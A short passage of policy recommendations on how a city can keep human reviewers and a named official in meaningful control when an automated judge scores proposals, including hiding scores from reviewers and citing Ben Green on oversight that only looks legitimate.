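The city should hide the judge's scores until reviewers have recorded their verdicts and reasons. None of these experiments tested whether seeing a score influences reviewers, but hiding the scores has no drawback. The proposals that the judge scored highly and the reviewers rejected are the best place to look for faults in the criteria. If the city then changes the criteria and runs the search again, the new proposals need new reviewers.

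Finally, a named official should be responsible for the decision. Das and colleagues cite Ben Green's warning that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate without giving people meaningful protection. Requiring only a signature would do this, so the official should have to explain, without referring to the score, why the chosen proposal is likely to work and what result would lead the city to end it. The official also needs enough time to read the reviewers' objections and the authority to reject the whole list.
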